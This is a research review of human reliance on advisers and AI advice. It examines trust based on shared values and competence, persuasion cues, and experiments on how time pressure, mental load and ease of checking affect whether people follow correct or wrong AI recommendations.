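An honest assistant who knows no more than the customer deserves a weight of 0.5. One who adds 4 litres deserves much less, and perfect knowledge of the room would hardly raise that weight. An adviser's competence should therefore matter a lot when adviser and customer share the same aims, but little when their aims conflict. Hidden aims do more damage than open ones because a customer who knew about the extra 4 litres could subtract them and still benefit from the assistant's knowledge.

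Timothy Earle and George Cvetkovich, psychologists who study public attitudes to risk, argued in the 1990s that people trust strangers and institutions that seem to share their values. A definition reproduced by InterPARES Trust describes this "social trust" as a willingness to rely on those responsible for decisions about technology, the environment, medicine or public safety. Few people can judge how well an agency stores nuclear waste, but people can form an impression of whether it shares their values. In this theory, trust depends on salient values, meaning those that seem to matter in the situation.

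Earle and Cvetkovich asked people about a nuclear waste agency in two studies published in 1999. *Trust in motives, trust in competence* (Twyman, Harvey and Harries, 2008) reports that trust in the agency correlated at 0.66 and 0.68 with how similar people thought its values were to their own. These strong correlations don't establish whether trust or perceived similarity came first, because people who already trusted the agency may have assumed that it shared their values.

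Michael Siegrist, Earle and Heinz Gutscher combined this idea with perceived competence. In their model, people trust an adviser's motives when the adviser shares their values, and have confidence in the adviser's ability when the adviser has performed well in the past. Each makes people more willing to cooperate. Trust in motives can also affect how people interpret performance, so that they judge an error less harshly if they think the adviser means well.

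Twyman and colleagues tested the model by having 152 students estimate the yearly risk of death from activities such as hang-gliding, mining and taking ecstasy. For each activity, the students saw one estimate from a government agency and another from a consumer organisation. One adviser's errors had a standard deviation of 5 per cent of the true risk and the other's 20 per cent. For the first 16 activities, the students saw the right answer after each judgement, so they could learn which adviser was better. They then judged 16 more without feedback.

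Each adviser came with a photograph and a short text in which it either agreed or disagreed with the student on all five statements about values, such as "money matters more than most things". On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means equal influence, the more accurate adviser scored 0.61 when it was the government agency and 0.58 when it was the consumer organisation. The more accurate adviser had more influence if it also shared the student's values. The effects of accuracy and values were separate, and Twyman and colleagues found no sign that shared values made students more forgiving of poor performance.

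A student who combined the two estimates as accurately as possible would have put a weight of about 0.94 on the better adviser (20² / (20² + 5²)). The students learned much less than that from 16 rounds of feedback. They also let values influence them on a question of fact, although an opinion about money is not evidence of how dangerous hang-gliding is. Advisers of the same sex and age group as the student also had more influence, so some of the effect may come from a general preference for people like oneself rather than from shared aims.

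In the paint example, competence matters less when aims conflict, but the students showed no such pattern, perhaps because neither organisation stood to gain from misleading them. Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Competence Matter?*, did find that a person's character changes how much their competence adds to trust. They also found that "situational assurance", meaning circumstances that make it safe to depend on someone, can substitute for good character. People who think a company's reputation or the law will stop a chatbot from misleading them may therefore judge it on competence alone.

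Surveys suggest that people don't always judge motives and competence separately. When Siegrist and colleagues asked about electromagnetic fields, confidence was directly linked to trust in motives but only weakly linked to past performance. They suggested that people who knew little about the subject couldn't judge past performance and relied on motives instead. A later survey by Earle and Siegrist partly supported this explanation. Past performance was more closely linked to confidence for a familiar risk, but the results for an unfamiliar risk didn't repeat the earlier pattern. If the explanation is right, a chatbot that seems to share a user's values could also seem more knowledgeable, particularly to a novice.

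### How haste could work through authority

People may rely more on perceived expertise when they are short of attention. Dual-process theories of persuasion distinguish between changing one's mind after thinking about the arguments and changing it because of a simple cue, such as the speaker's credentials. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo called these the central and peripheral routes. Shelly Chaiken called the corresponding ways of thinking systematic and heuristic. These theories predict that people will depend more on cues when they can't think hard about a message or have little reason to.

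Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested this with 145 students at the University of Missouri. The students listened to a recorded proposal that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam to graduate. Half learned that the university might change its policies the following year, when they could be affected, and half that any change would come in ten years. Half thought the proposal came from a commission chaired by a Princeton professor, and half that a high-school class had written it. Half heard eight strong arguments, supported by data, and half heard eight weak ones, based on opinions and anecdotes.

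The students then rated the exam. Their average attitudes, in standardised scores where higher means more favourable, were:

| Source and arguments | Change next year | Change in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, strong | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Commission, weak | −0.38 | 0.25 |
| School class, strong | 0.61 | −0.12 |
| School class, weak | −0.58 | −0.64 |

Averaged across conditions, strong arguments raised the score by 1.1 when the change was close and by 0.3 when it was ten years away. The expert source raised it by 0.1 when the change was close and by 0.7 when it was ten years away. When the exam wouldn't affect the listeners, weak arguments from the commission did almost as well as strong ones. Students with nothing at stake remembered as many of the arguments as the others did, so they had listened, but they seem not to have evaluated what they heard.

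The evidence for the expert cue is weaker than it looks from the averages. The finding that expertise mattered more when the exam was distant was only just statistically significant (F = 3.92, p < 0.05). Neither group that heard the commission's proposal for a distant exam was significantly more favourable than the 18 students who heard no proposal (average −0.18). Students in the study were also giving opinions rather than making a decision of their own with an adviser's help.

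In a check on the method, attributing the proposal to the commission raised the author's rated qualifications from 5.7 to 6.8 on an 11-point scale, while strong arguments raised them from 4.9 to 7.6. Students inferred expertise more from the arguments they heard than from what they were told about the author. A chatbot's confident, well-organised answer might also make it seem more expert, so researchers can't assume that perceived expertise stays constant when they change the quality or style of the advice.

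Other experiments suggest that cues besides expertise can persuade people. Chaiken (1980) found that people with little at stake were persuaded more by one argument from a likeable speaker than by five from an unlikeable one. People with more at stake leaned slightly towards the five arguments. Petty and colleagues objected that the number of arguments can itself be a cue, since listeners can count arguments without thinking about their content, so they kept the number constant. In Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann's *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, whether sports celebrities or ordinary people endorsed a product in a magazine advertisement mattered more to readers who had little interest in the product. A sense that an adviser is "on my side" could likewise persuade people without their considering whether the adviser really shares their aims.

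The theory has critics. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) argue that there is only one route to persuasion. They treat a speaker's credentials as evidence, just like arguments, and say credentials seem to need less thought mainly because experimenters present them in a few words before a long message. If so, a hurried user should respond to an "expert" badge but not to the same information in a long report on the system's accuracy. Stiff, in *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues*, reviewed the earlier studies and preferred a model in which people's mental capacity expands to meet demand, so they could attend to both the speaker and the arguments. Tests of whether personal stakes make people evaluate arguments more fairly have given "somewhat unstable results", according to *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*.

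None of these experiments put people under time pressure, but Petty and colleagues expected anything that makes it harder to think about a message, such as distraction, to have a similar effect. A hurried person might therefore follow the machine because they only have time to judge that it's the expert, and might ignore the same advice from a source without that reputation.

### What each account predicts

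The table gives each account's predictions about how often people follow advice when one condition changes and the advice itself stays the same.

| Change | Limited time and attention | Perceived expertise | Shared values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less time | More following of anything that looks acceptable | No change, unless haste makes people depend more on signs of expertise | No change, unless haste makes people depend more on signs of similarity |
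| More mental load | More following if the load comes from the task, possibly less if it comes from the advice | As for less time | As for less time |
| Rewards for accuracy | Less following of weak advice, because people set a higher standard or check more | Little change, or more following if people think the adviser is better than they are | Little change if the adviser seems to want accuracy too |
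| Feedback on the adviser's errors | Less following, because people think of how advice can fail | Less following, mainly on similar questions | Less following, but people forgive an adviser who shares their values more easily |
| Label showing more expertise | No change | More following | No change, unless the label also suggests different aims |
| Stated values closer to the person's own | No change | No change, unless shared values make the adviser seem more competent | More following, mostly when values bear on the choice |

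Researchers can best separate the accounts by changing the adviser's label or stated values in a way that affects only one belief. Many labels affect two beliefs. For example, "Built by a drug company" suggests both knowledge of medicines and an interest in selling them, so researchers need to ask participants how they judge the adviser's knowledge and its aims. Even if a label changes how often people defer, limited attention could still explain the effect, because under the checking rule from the previous section, people have less reason to check an expert's advice.

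Researchers can test why people follow bad advice by paying them for accurate answers. If participants defer because checking isn't worth the effort, payment should make them check more. But payment gives them no reason to change if they think the algorithm is more accurate than they are, and it may even make them copy the advice more often. This test works only if participants have some way to check the advice, because otherwise payment can't help them, whatever their reason for deferring.

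Experiments that vary only time pressure or mental load can't distinguish people who satisfice, or settle for a good-enough answer, from people who use expertise as a shortcut, because both should follow more advice. Feedback on errors has a similar weakness, since people who then follow less advice may have become more alert or may think less of the adviser. Experiments can better separate these explanations by varying both time pressure and whether the adviser is labelled an expert. If time pressure increases deference only through authority, people in a hurry should follow the labelled expert more, with little change in how much they follow an adviser they consider a novice.

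Even that result would need careful interpretation. Suppose that checking catches 60 per cent of errors, that an uncaught error wastes 10 minutes, and that a user thinks the expert system is wrong 2 per cent of the time and the novice 20 per cent. Checking then saves an average of 0.12 minutes for the expert and 1.2 minutes for the novice. Suppose also that the user checks only when the saving outweighs the time a check takes, and that a user in a hurry counts each minute of checking as two. If a check takes 0.1 minutes, haste makes the user stop checking the expert but not the novice. If it takes 1 minute, the user never checked the expert, and haste makes them stop checking the novice. Under this rule, haste can increase deference to either adviser, so experimenters also need to record how often people check each one when they aren't in a hurry.

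## Experiments that limit people's time

If people follow advice because they have no time to look further, a tighter deadline should make them follow more of it, including more of the wrong advice. Several experiments have tested this by putting a timer on the screen. Their results conflict, partly because they measured reliance in different ways.

### A chatbot that was sometimes wrong

In the preprint *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, where each question has a wrong answer that comes quickly to mind. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

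In Shaw and Nave's Study 1, 121 people answered questions alone and 238 could open a chatbot beside each question. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. Participants opened it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they opened it, they gave its answer 92.7 per cent of the time if it was right and 79.8 per cent of the time if it was wrong. People working alone got 45.8 per cent of the questions right. People with access to the chatbot got 71.0 per cent right when it was set to be right and 31.5 per cent when it was set to be wrong. Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender".

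When participants consulted a wrong chatbot, they gave its answer 79.8 per cent of the time, but some would have made the same mistake anyway, because its answer was the one that people tend to give without help. Participants gave no answer before consulting it, so the number of these cases can only be estimated roughly, from the accuracy figures. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all questions, but participants opened the chatbot on only 52.8 per cent of them. If it made no difference when they left it closed, it lowered accuracy by 14.3 / 0.528, or about 27 points, when they opened it. So in 100 consultations with a wrong chatbot, people gave its answer about 80 times, but they would otherwise have been right in only about 27 of those cases.

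If the people who opened the chatbot would have got 46 questions in 100 right on their own, they still got more than half of these wrong because the chatbot gave them wrong advice. Average confidence was 77 per cent among people who had the chatbot and 65 per cent among those who didn't, and it didn't fall significantly as the chatbot gave more wrong answers.

### Thirty seconds per question

Study 2 added a deadline of 30 seconds per question for 228 of its 485 participants. The other 257 had no time limit. Everyone could open the chatbot on six questions and had to answer one, chosen at random, without it.

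| Shaw and Nave, Study 2 | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which people opened the chatbot | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed it when it was right | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed it when it was wrong | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Right answers, chatbot available | 51.9% | 38.9% |
| Right answers, no chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |

The deadline put people under pressure, because their accuracy without the chatbot fell by 14 points. But they didn't turn to the chatbot more often, and those who did were no more likely to follow its wrong answers. Multiplying the first row by the third suggests that, without the deadline, people adopted a wrong answer from the chatbot on about 40 per cent of the questions where one was available, compared with about 36 per cent with the deadline.

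The deadline may still have slightly increased how often people followed wrong answers. Based on the approximate number of trials, the 95 per cent interval for the change runs from about −9 to +4 percentage points. The true interval is wider, because each person answered several questions. Shaw and Nave tested whether the deadline changed how well people told right advice from wrong, and found no reliable change (p = 0.102).

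People followed the chatbot's correct answers less often under the deadline, which is the opposite of what would be expected if time pressure made people defer more. Some of them probably ran out of time. They had 30 seconds to open the chatbot, ask it the question, read the reply and type an answer, and Shaw and Nave counted unanswered questions as wrong.

The time limit also didn't change how much people's accuracy depended on whether the chatbot was right. Among the 315 participants who opened it at least twice, accuracy without a limit was 80.0 per cent when the chatbot was right and 20.4 per cent when it was wrong, a gap of about 60 points. With the limit, the figures were 71.3 and 12.1 per cent, a gap of about 59 points.

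Participants who said they trusted AI more were much more likely to follow the chatbot. A one-standard-deviation increase in trust multiplied the odds of following it by about 2.5. If time pressure made people rely more on a machine's reputation, this link should have been stronger under the deadline, but it was about the same (p = 0.696 for the difference). This test is fairly weak because participants answered the trust questions after the puzzles, so their experience with the chatbot may have affected their answers. It is also weak because trust is broader than a belief that the machine knows more.

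Some commentators have nevertheless taken the study to show that haste increases deference. The best support for this comes from Shaw and Nave's pooled analysis of this study, Study 1 and a third study on payment and feedback. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, time pressure roughly tripled the odds that they adopted its answer rather than rejecting it and answering correctly (odds ratio 3.19, 95 per cent interval 1.03 to 9.88).

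This comparison leaves out people who rejected the chatbot's answer and then made a different mistake. Under time pressure their share rose by about 8 points, to 13.8 per cent, while the share who rejected the answer and got the question right fell by about 12 points, to 6.2 per cent. The share who adopted the wrong answer rose only from about 76 to 80 per cent. The ratio of adopters to successful rejecters tripled, from about 76/18 = 4.2 to 80/6.2 = 12.9, but it would have reached 12.3 even if the share of adopters hadn't changed, so almost all of the increase comes from hurried people who rejected the chatbot's answer and then couldn't solve the puzzle.

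The 80 per cent figure is also hard to reconcile with the 72.3 per cent in Study 2, the only study with a deadline. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which could arise if one figure excludes unanswered questions and the other includes them.

### Pathologists with ten seconds

People often interpret the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues as evidence for the opposite conclusion. The experts in it judged 20 images alone, then judged the same images weeks later with an AI's estimates. In each round, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown.

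The average reliance score, on the 0-to-1 scale described in the first section, was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). In each condition, experts gave up a correct judgement after wrong advice in 19 of 280 assessments. In these cases, their final estimates were off by an average of 19.4 points without the countdown and 27.8 with it, and Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made the errors more severe. But with only 19 cases in each condition and errors that varied widely, the difference of 8.4 points has a standard error of about 6, so it could easily be due to chance.

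The rise from 0.48 to 0.54 may reflect random inconsistency in people's estimates, which also raises this score. Suppose an expert ignores the AI's estimate of 60 and estimates 40 the first time and 45 the second. She scores 5 / (5 + 15) = 0.25. If haste makes her less consistent, so that she estimates 35 and then 45, her score rises to 10 / (10 + 15) = 0.40, even though she still ignores the AI.

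The score can get surprisingly high this way. Suppose an expert's answers would follow a bell curve if she looked at an image many times, and the AI's estimate equals their average. If she ignores the AI, her expected score is about 0.57, higher than the experts' average in either condition. Her expected score is lower when the AI's estimate is further from her average, but it rises again as her answers vary more. The countdown did make the experts' unaided estimates worse, raising their average error from 13.6 points to 15.3.

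Rosbach and colleagues also used a regression, which takes the direction of movement into account, to predict each final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's estimate. With the countdown, the weight on the expert's first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50, and the weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48.

Inconsistency can produce this pattern too. If an expert ignores the AI and simply looks at the image again, her first estimate and the AI's estimate are both imperfect clues to the true percentage, so both help to predict what she will say. Let t² be the variance of the true percentages across images, s² the variance of her errors and a² the variance of the AI's errors, and suppose that all the errors are independent. The regression then gives the AI's estimate a weight of

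t²s² / (t²s² + t²a² + s²a²)

If the standard deviation is 25 points for the images and 15 for each set of errors, the weight is 0.42, even though she paid no attention to the AI. If haste raises the standard deviation of her errors to 18, the weight rises to 0.49. These values are invented, and the weight would be lower for an expert who tends to repeat her own mistakes. But they show that a rise as large as the one in the study can occur even if nobody relied on the AI more.

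The experts probably used the AI to some extent. Their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But the round without the AI always came first, so seeing the images a second time may have helped. The study had no comparison group that estimated every image twice without the AI, so it can't show how much of the change in their estimates was ordinary inconsistency.

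Even if the effect is real, it may not carry over to hospitals. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists are usually short of time because they have many specimens to examine, and they don't face a countdown on each one.

### Advice before or after a first answer

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest sign that time pressure increases reliance on AI advice. Participants played doctors treating sick aliens. For each alien, they used a list of symptoms and a set of rules to work out which medicine to prescribe. One medicine was best, another worked but treated fewer symptoms, and several were wrong. An AI recommended the best medicine about 60 per cent of the time, the second-best 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent.

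Some participants saw the AI's recommendation together with the puzzle. Others gave an answer first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. A third group got a random mix of puzzles with immediate advice, advice after a first answer, and no advice. A fourth group never saw any advice. Under time pressure, participants saw one clock counting down the whole session and another counting down a recommended 60 seconds for each alien. The second clock turned red when it reached zero, but participants could keep working.

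In the larger experiment, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes, either with or without the clocks. Swaroop and colleagues counted someone as overrelying when that person gave the same answer as the AI and the answer was wrong or second-best.

| When advice appeared | Overreliance without clocks | Overreliance with clocks | Seconds per puzzle, without and with clocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the puzzle | 41% | 59% | 76, 41 |
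| After a first answer | 36% | 44% | 79, 55 |
| Random mixture | 50% | 44% | 76, 54 |

Without clocks, the three groups didn't differ significantly in how much they overrelied on the advice. With clocks, people who saw the advice straight away overrelied more than either of the other groups (p = 0.04 for each comparison) and also worked faster, as you would expect if they were satisficing, or settling for an answer that seemed good enough.

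Another reason the result fits satisficing is that half of the bad recommendations were medicines that worked but weren't the best. Participants could check fairly easily that such a medicine worked, and a satisficer would then stop looking for a better one. Someone who did this was relying on the AI without deferring to it in the strict sense. The overreliance rate combines these people with those who accepted a wrong medicine without checking it, so a rise in the rate could come from either group.

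Taking the advice was also reasonable, because every session lasted 20 minutes and time saved on one alien could go to the next. A rough total for each group is 20 minutes divided by the average time per puzzle, multiplied by the average score (1 for the best medicine, 0.5 for the second-best). With clocks, this comes to about 22 points for people who saw the advice first, 17 for those who saw it second and 14 for those without advice. Their accuracy per puzzle was 74, 76 and 51 per cent respectively, so the group that overrelied most was barely less accurate than the group that answered before seeing the advice, and it treated many more aliens.

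Everyone had the same 20 minutes, with or without a clock. The clocks only made the time visible and suggested a pace. The experiment therefore shows what people do when they feel hurried, which may differ from what they do when they don't have enough time to finish.

A smaller experiment with 159 people gave weaker results. Each participant worked through four five-minute blocks, with clocks on the screen in every other block. Overreliance among those who saw the advice first was 51 per cent without clocks and 56 per cent with them, a difference that wasn't significant (p = 0.13). Swaroop and colleagues noticed that people who had worked with the clocks kept the same pace after the clocks disappeared. That makes it hard to measure the effect of haste by comparing the same person with and without a timer. Each expert in the pathology study also worked under both conditions, so a lasting effect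 of the countdown could have hidden part of a real difference.

Overreliance also depended heavily on the individual. In both experiments, Swaroop and colleagues could predict from the first half of the session which participants would overrely more in the second.

### Thirty seconds for a bonus

In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People are bad at this and get about 55 per cent right. Participants judged each review, saw an AI's verdict and could then change their answer. For a third of the reviews, they had to be right within 30 seconds to earn a 50-cent bonus. The AI was wrong about half of the reviews, though participants didn't know this.

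The time limit was generous, but people hurried more than they needed to, taking about 20 seconds per review compared with about 30 when there was no limit. Haduong and Smith conclude that the timer led people to rely more on the AI. One participant did say they simply went along with the AI's decision in the timed rounds.

The averages don't show hurried people following the AI more, which would have meant both correcting more of their wrong answers after right advice and dropping more of their right answers after wrong advice. When the AI's verdict came with an explanation, people under the time limit did drop more right answers, but they also corrected fewer wrong ones. They seem to have become worse at telling good advice from bad, without following more of it overall. When the verdict came without an explanation, the limit made little difference to corrections, and people dropped somewhat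 more right answers.

None of these changes was reliable. In the regressions, time pressure predicted how accurate people's final answers were, but it didn't predict either measure of reliance. The measures were also rather noisy for each person. Each participant judged eight reviews under the time limit, and the AI was wrong about four of them. People's first answers were right about half the time, so each person had about two chances to drop a right answer because of wrong advice.

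### Other experiments

Earlier research is also inconclusive. Rice and colleagues (2008) found that people relied more on automation under time limits, while Rieger and Manzey (2022) found that they relied on it less. Rosbach and colleagues, who report both results, suggest that the effect depends on the task or the setting. They also mention a 2022 experiment on how people judge prices, in which time pressure did not significantly change how strongly an initial figure affected the final judgement.

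In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi and colleagues (2022) studied people who predicted students' performance with an AI's help. According to Rosbach and colleagues' summary, people with less time adjusted less from the AI's prediction. Later papers describe the change in timing differently. Swaroop and colleagues write that people had more time for the task, while Haduong and Smith write that they had to wait before seeing the advice. More time for the task lets people examine the advice, while a wait lets them form their own view first, so an effect of waiting could come from the order in which people got the advice as much as from the time they had.

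Cao and colleagues (2023) studied time pressure when people answer first and see the advice afterwards. According to Swaroop and colleagues, reliance rose in some cases and fell in others, depending on the type of task and when the pressure began. A deadline on the first answer may leave people with a poor answer that they are glad to replace, while a deadline on the revision may leave them little time to consider the advice, so they keep what they have. For example, if the paint customer in the previous section had to guess in five seconds, she would have good reason to take an honest assistant's figure, but if she had measured the room carefully and then had five seconds to reconsider, she would probably keep her own.

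Some researchers assume that time pressure increases reliance. A 2026 study proposed an "offloading score" to measure how much people leave to an AI, and used this assumption to validate it. That is risky because experiments have produced mixed results on whether the assumption is true. If time pressure had no effect on reliance in the task, an accurate score would stay the same and fail the validation.

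### Whether access and order explain the results

Two differences between the experiments might explain their conflicting results. In some, the advice was already on the screen, while in others people had to ask for it. And in some, people had their own answer before they saw the advice.

| Experiment | How people got the advice | Own answer first? | Time limit | Change in reliance under time pressure |
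|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, Study 2 | Had to ask | Not required | 30 seconds | Followed wrong advice in 72% of cases instead of 75% |
| Swaroop and colleagues, advice first | On screen | No | 60 seconds, recommended | Overreliance 59% instead of 41% |
| Swaroop and colleagues, advice second | On screen | Yes | 60 seconds, recommended | Overreliance 44% instead of 36% |
| Haduong and Smith | On screen | Yes | 30 seconds to earn a bonus | No reliable change |
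| Rosbach and colleagues | On screen | Yes, at least two weeks before | 10 seconds | Score of 0.54 instead of 0.48; no more right answers dropped |

(The figures for Swaroop and colleagues come from their larger experiment.)

Time limits increased deference by far the most when the advice was on the screen and people had no answer yet. This fits the effort-accuracy account, because copying the advice saves the most work in that situation. Asking a chatbot, by contrast, uses up some of the limited time.

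In practice, the experts in the pathology study were closer to people who see the advice first, so the small increase in their scores fits the pattern, if it is real. They had already given their own answers, but at least two weeks earlier, and they probably didn't remember them for each of the 20 images. In the second round, they saw the AI's estimate before they had made a new one of their own.

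This explanation is still a hypothesis. None of these experiments had one group ask for advice and another see it automatically under the same deadline, so all the evidence on access comes from comparing different tasks. The tasks differ in other ways that could matter as much. The chatbot users had a fixed number of puzzles and gained nothing by finishing early, while the alien doctors could use the time they saved to treat more patients. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people were already inclined to give, so three-quarters of users followed them even without a deadline. That left less room for an increase. Only the alien puzzles offered an answer that was good enough without being the best.

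The evidence on order is better, because Swaroop and colleagues varied it directly, but it isn't conclusive. Adding clocks raised overreliance by 18 percentage points when the advice came first and by 8 when it came second. Calculated from the published averages and standard errors, the difference between these increases is 10 points, with a 95 per cent interval from about −7 to 27, so time pressure might have the same effect in either order. The significant difference between the groups with clocks, and the lack of one without them, doesn't establish that the clocks affected one group more than the other.

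That comparison included about 180 people. An experiment would need roughly 1,000 to have a good chance of detecting a 10-point difference, and more if it also compared advice shown on the screen with advice people had to request.

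## Experiments that change mental load and the cost of checking

A deadline limits how long people can think, but people with plenty of time may still have little attention to spare. A doctor might spend ten minutes on a prescription, for example, but be interrupted too often to think it through. Under the checking rule from the theory section, people weigh the expected benefit of a check against the time and effort it takes. Mental load should therefore act much like a deadline, because it makes checking harder. Researchers can also change the difficulty of checking directly by making mistakes in the advice easier or harder to spot, which has had clearer effects than adding load.

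### Load from other tasks

Writers on medical software often take it as given that busy people miss more of its mistakes. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch software errors when the software has generally been reliable, when they are multitasking and when they are at the end of a shift. This combines three conditions, so it doesn't isolate the effect of load. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* links automation bias to cognitive load more directly, and argues that explanations can reduce the bias only if they reduce the load. Both papers rely on earlier research for these claims.

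*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) found that complex tasks and interruptions had no effect on how often participants made errors by relying on prescribing software, though the researchers had expected both to increase such errors. The software warned about prescribing errors, but some of its warnings were wrong and it missed some real errors. Participants overlooked mistakes when it gave no warning (omission errors) and acted on wrong warnings (commission errors). Correct warnings greatly reduced the number of prescribing errors.

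Only the commission errors clearly count as overreliance. An omission error is harder to classify, because the software has recommended nothing. A doctor who sees no warning may still be deferring to the software, by taking the absence of a warning as a sign that the prescription is safe. Weight of advice and switching measures can't capture this, since there is no advice to move towards.

The lack of an effect is hard to interpret. The interruptions may not have been demanding enough. If participants rarely checked the software even without interruptions, extra load could not have reduced their checking much. Load could also have led some people to accept warnings and others to dismiss them, leaving the average unchanged. Researchers could tell these possibilities apart by recording what participants looked up before each decision and measuring their performance on a second task, such as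 remembering a string of digits.

Another problem with using complexity to vary load is that a complex prescription is harder to check as well as harder to write. An interruption adds load without changing the prescription. An experiment on the effort of checking needs to change only how hard the advice is to check.

### Making mistakes easier to spot

Contrary to many researchers' hopes, most early experiments found that people did not catch more of an AI's mistakes when it explained its answers. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suggested that the explanations had been too much work. For example, reading an AI's written argument about a passage can take as much effort as reading the passage and answering the question oneself.

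To test this, they asked people to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. People working alone in pilot studies were right about as often (83.5 per cent). Some participants saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, or read it as a list of directions ("left, up, right"). Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who followed the path carefully could find the mistake.

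Solving a large maze is much harder than checking a highlighted path through it. On a 50 × 50 grid, someone solving the maze runs into dead ends and has to go back, while someone checking the path only has to trace it once to see whether it crosses a wall. On a 10 × 10 grid, both are quick. Written directions describe the same path, but the reader has to find each step on the maze.

Vasconcelos and colleagues also tried to keep people's trust in the AI constant. They never told participants how accurate it was, and gave feedback only during practice. The table shows how each change affected the odds that people followed a wrong suggestion. (The ratios treat the published estimates as log-odds, since many are too large to be differences in proportions.)

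| Comparison | Odds of following a wrong suggestion, as a multiple | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path instead of no explanation, easy mazes | 0.85 | 0.11 to 5.4 |
| Highlighted path instead of no explanation, medium mazes | 0.40 | 0.12 to 1.4 |
| Highlighted path instead of no explanation, hard mazes | 0.18 | 0.06 to 0.41 |
| Highlighted path instead of written directions, medium mazes | 0.20 | 0.06 to 0.57 |
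| Highlighted path instead of written directions, hard mazes | 0.20 | 0.08 to 0.50 |

If people follow half of the wrong suggestions without an explanation, an odds ratio of 0.18 means that they follow about 15 per cent with one they can check at a glance. Written directions gave the same information but took more work to check, and they reduced overreliance no more than giving no explanation. They did not increase it either, which would be expected if the mere presence of an explanation makes an AI seem more competent.

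Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that explanations help on hard tasks but not on easy or medium ones. The evidence for that contrast is weaker than the evidence that easy explanations work better than laborious ones. The interval for medium mazes includes both no benefit and a very large one. The interval for easy mazes is wider still, probably because people made few mistakes on them. Before the experiment, the researchers had removed any easy maze that even one of six testers got wrong. The comparison with written directions has a different weakness, because the researchers recruited that group later instead of randomly assigning people to the two kinds of explanation.

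In a further test on hard mazes, the highlighted path turned blue after it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version never followed a wrong suggestion. Each of them saw about three, which gave about 45 chances to follow one. Even if these were independent, the true rate of following wrong suggestions could be as high as 7 per cent. A more serious limitation is that a real system that could detect its own mistakes could correct them instead of marking them.

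Real explanations often contain nothing as easy to check as a wall. An AI's reasons for a wrong diagnosis may be as plausible as its reasons for a right one, so reading them may take effort and catch few errors. A chatbot that linked each legal citation to the court's own records would have made checking easier for the Butler Snow lawyer, much as the highlighted path did in the experiment, because an invented case would have had no record. A longer summary of the invented case would have taken more time to read without making the invention easier to detect.

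These results fit the idea that people weigh effort against accuracy, but they don't rule out satisficing. Highlighting made checking easier, but it also made the mistake visible, so someone who had no intention of checking might notice it. Even a satisficer would reject a path that visibly goes through a wall. Another study by Vasconcelos and colleagues supports weighing more directly. It used a method that measures how much money people will give up to avoid mental effort, and its 76 participants valued explanations more when they were easy to use and when the mazes were harder.

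### When the advice is the burden

Advice can add to people's mental load, as it did for the nurse in the theory section. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI that sometimes withholds advice reduces this load.

The study's 455 participants made eight decisions about personal finance, such as which credit card to choose. Each time, they picked an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their answer. Every problem had two good options and several poor ones. For one group, the AI gave advice on all eight decisions. For the other, it displayed "No advice available" on two decisions in the middle of the session. This group's instructions had explained that the AI would advise only when its input seemed useful. On the last two decisions, the AI advised everyone to choose a good option they hadn't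 picked.

Afterwards, participants rated how mentally demanding the tasks were on a scale from 1 to 5. Wolczynski and colleagues compared the 115 people who rated their own financial skills most highly with the other 340.

| | Advice every time | Advice sometimes withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Reported burden, self-rated experts | 2.64 | 2.14 |
| Reported burden, others | 2.81 | 2.81 |
| Accepted advice on last two decisions, self-rated experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
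| Accepted advice on last two decisions, others | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Self-rated experts reported about 20 per cent less burden when the AI sometimes withheld advice, and were more willing to accept the advice they did get. The other participants reported no change in burden and accepted slightly less advice, though that drop could be due to chance. Across both groups, each extra point of burden was associated with about 20 per cent lower odds of accepting the advice. The mental load of advice therefore seems to make people ignore it, which is consistent with the step-counting example in the theory section.

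The change over the session supports the same conclusion. When self-rated experts who got constant advice first gave a poor answer, they accepted the AI's correction 56.7 per cent of the time early on and 41.4 per cent later. Among those whose AI had withheld some advice, the rate rose from 60.6 to 67.2 per cent. The advice was good throughout, so the decline can't be a reaction to the AI's mistakes. But these figures come from only 182 answers.

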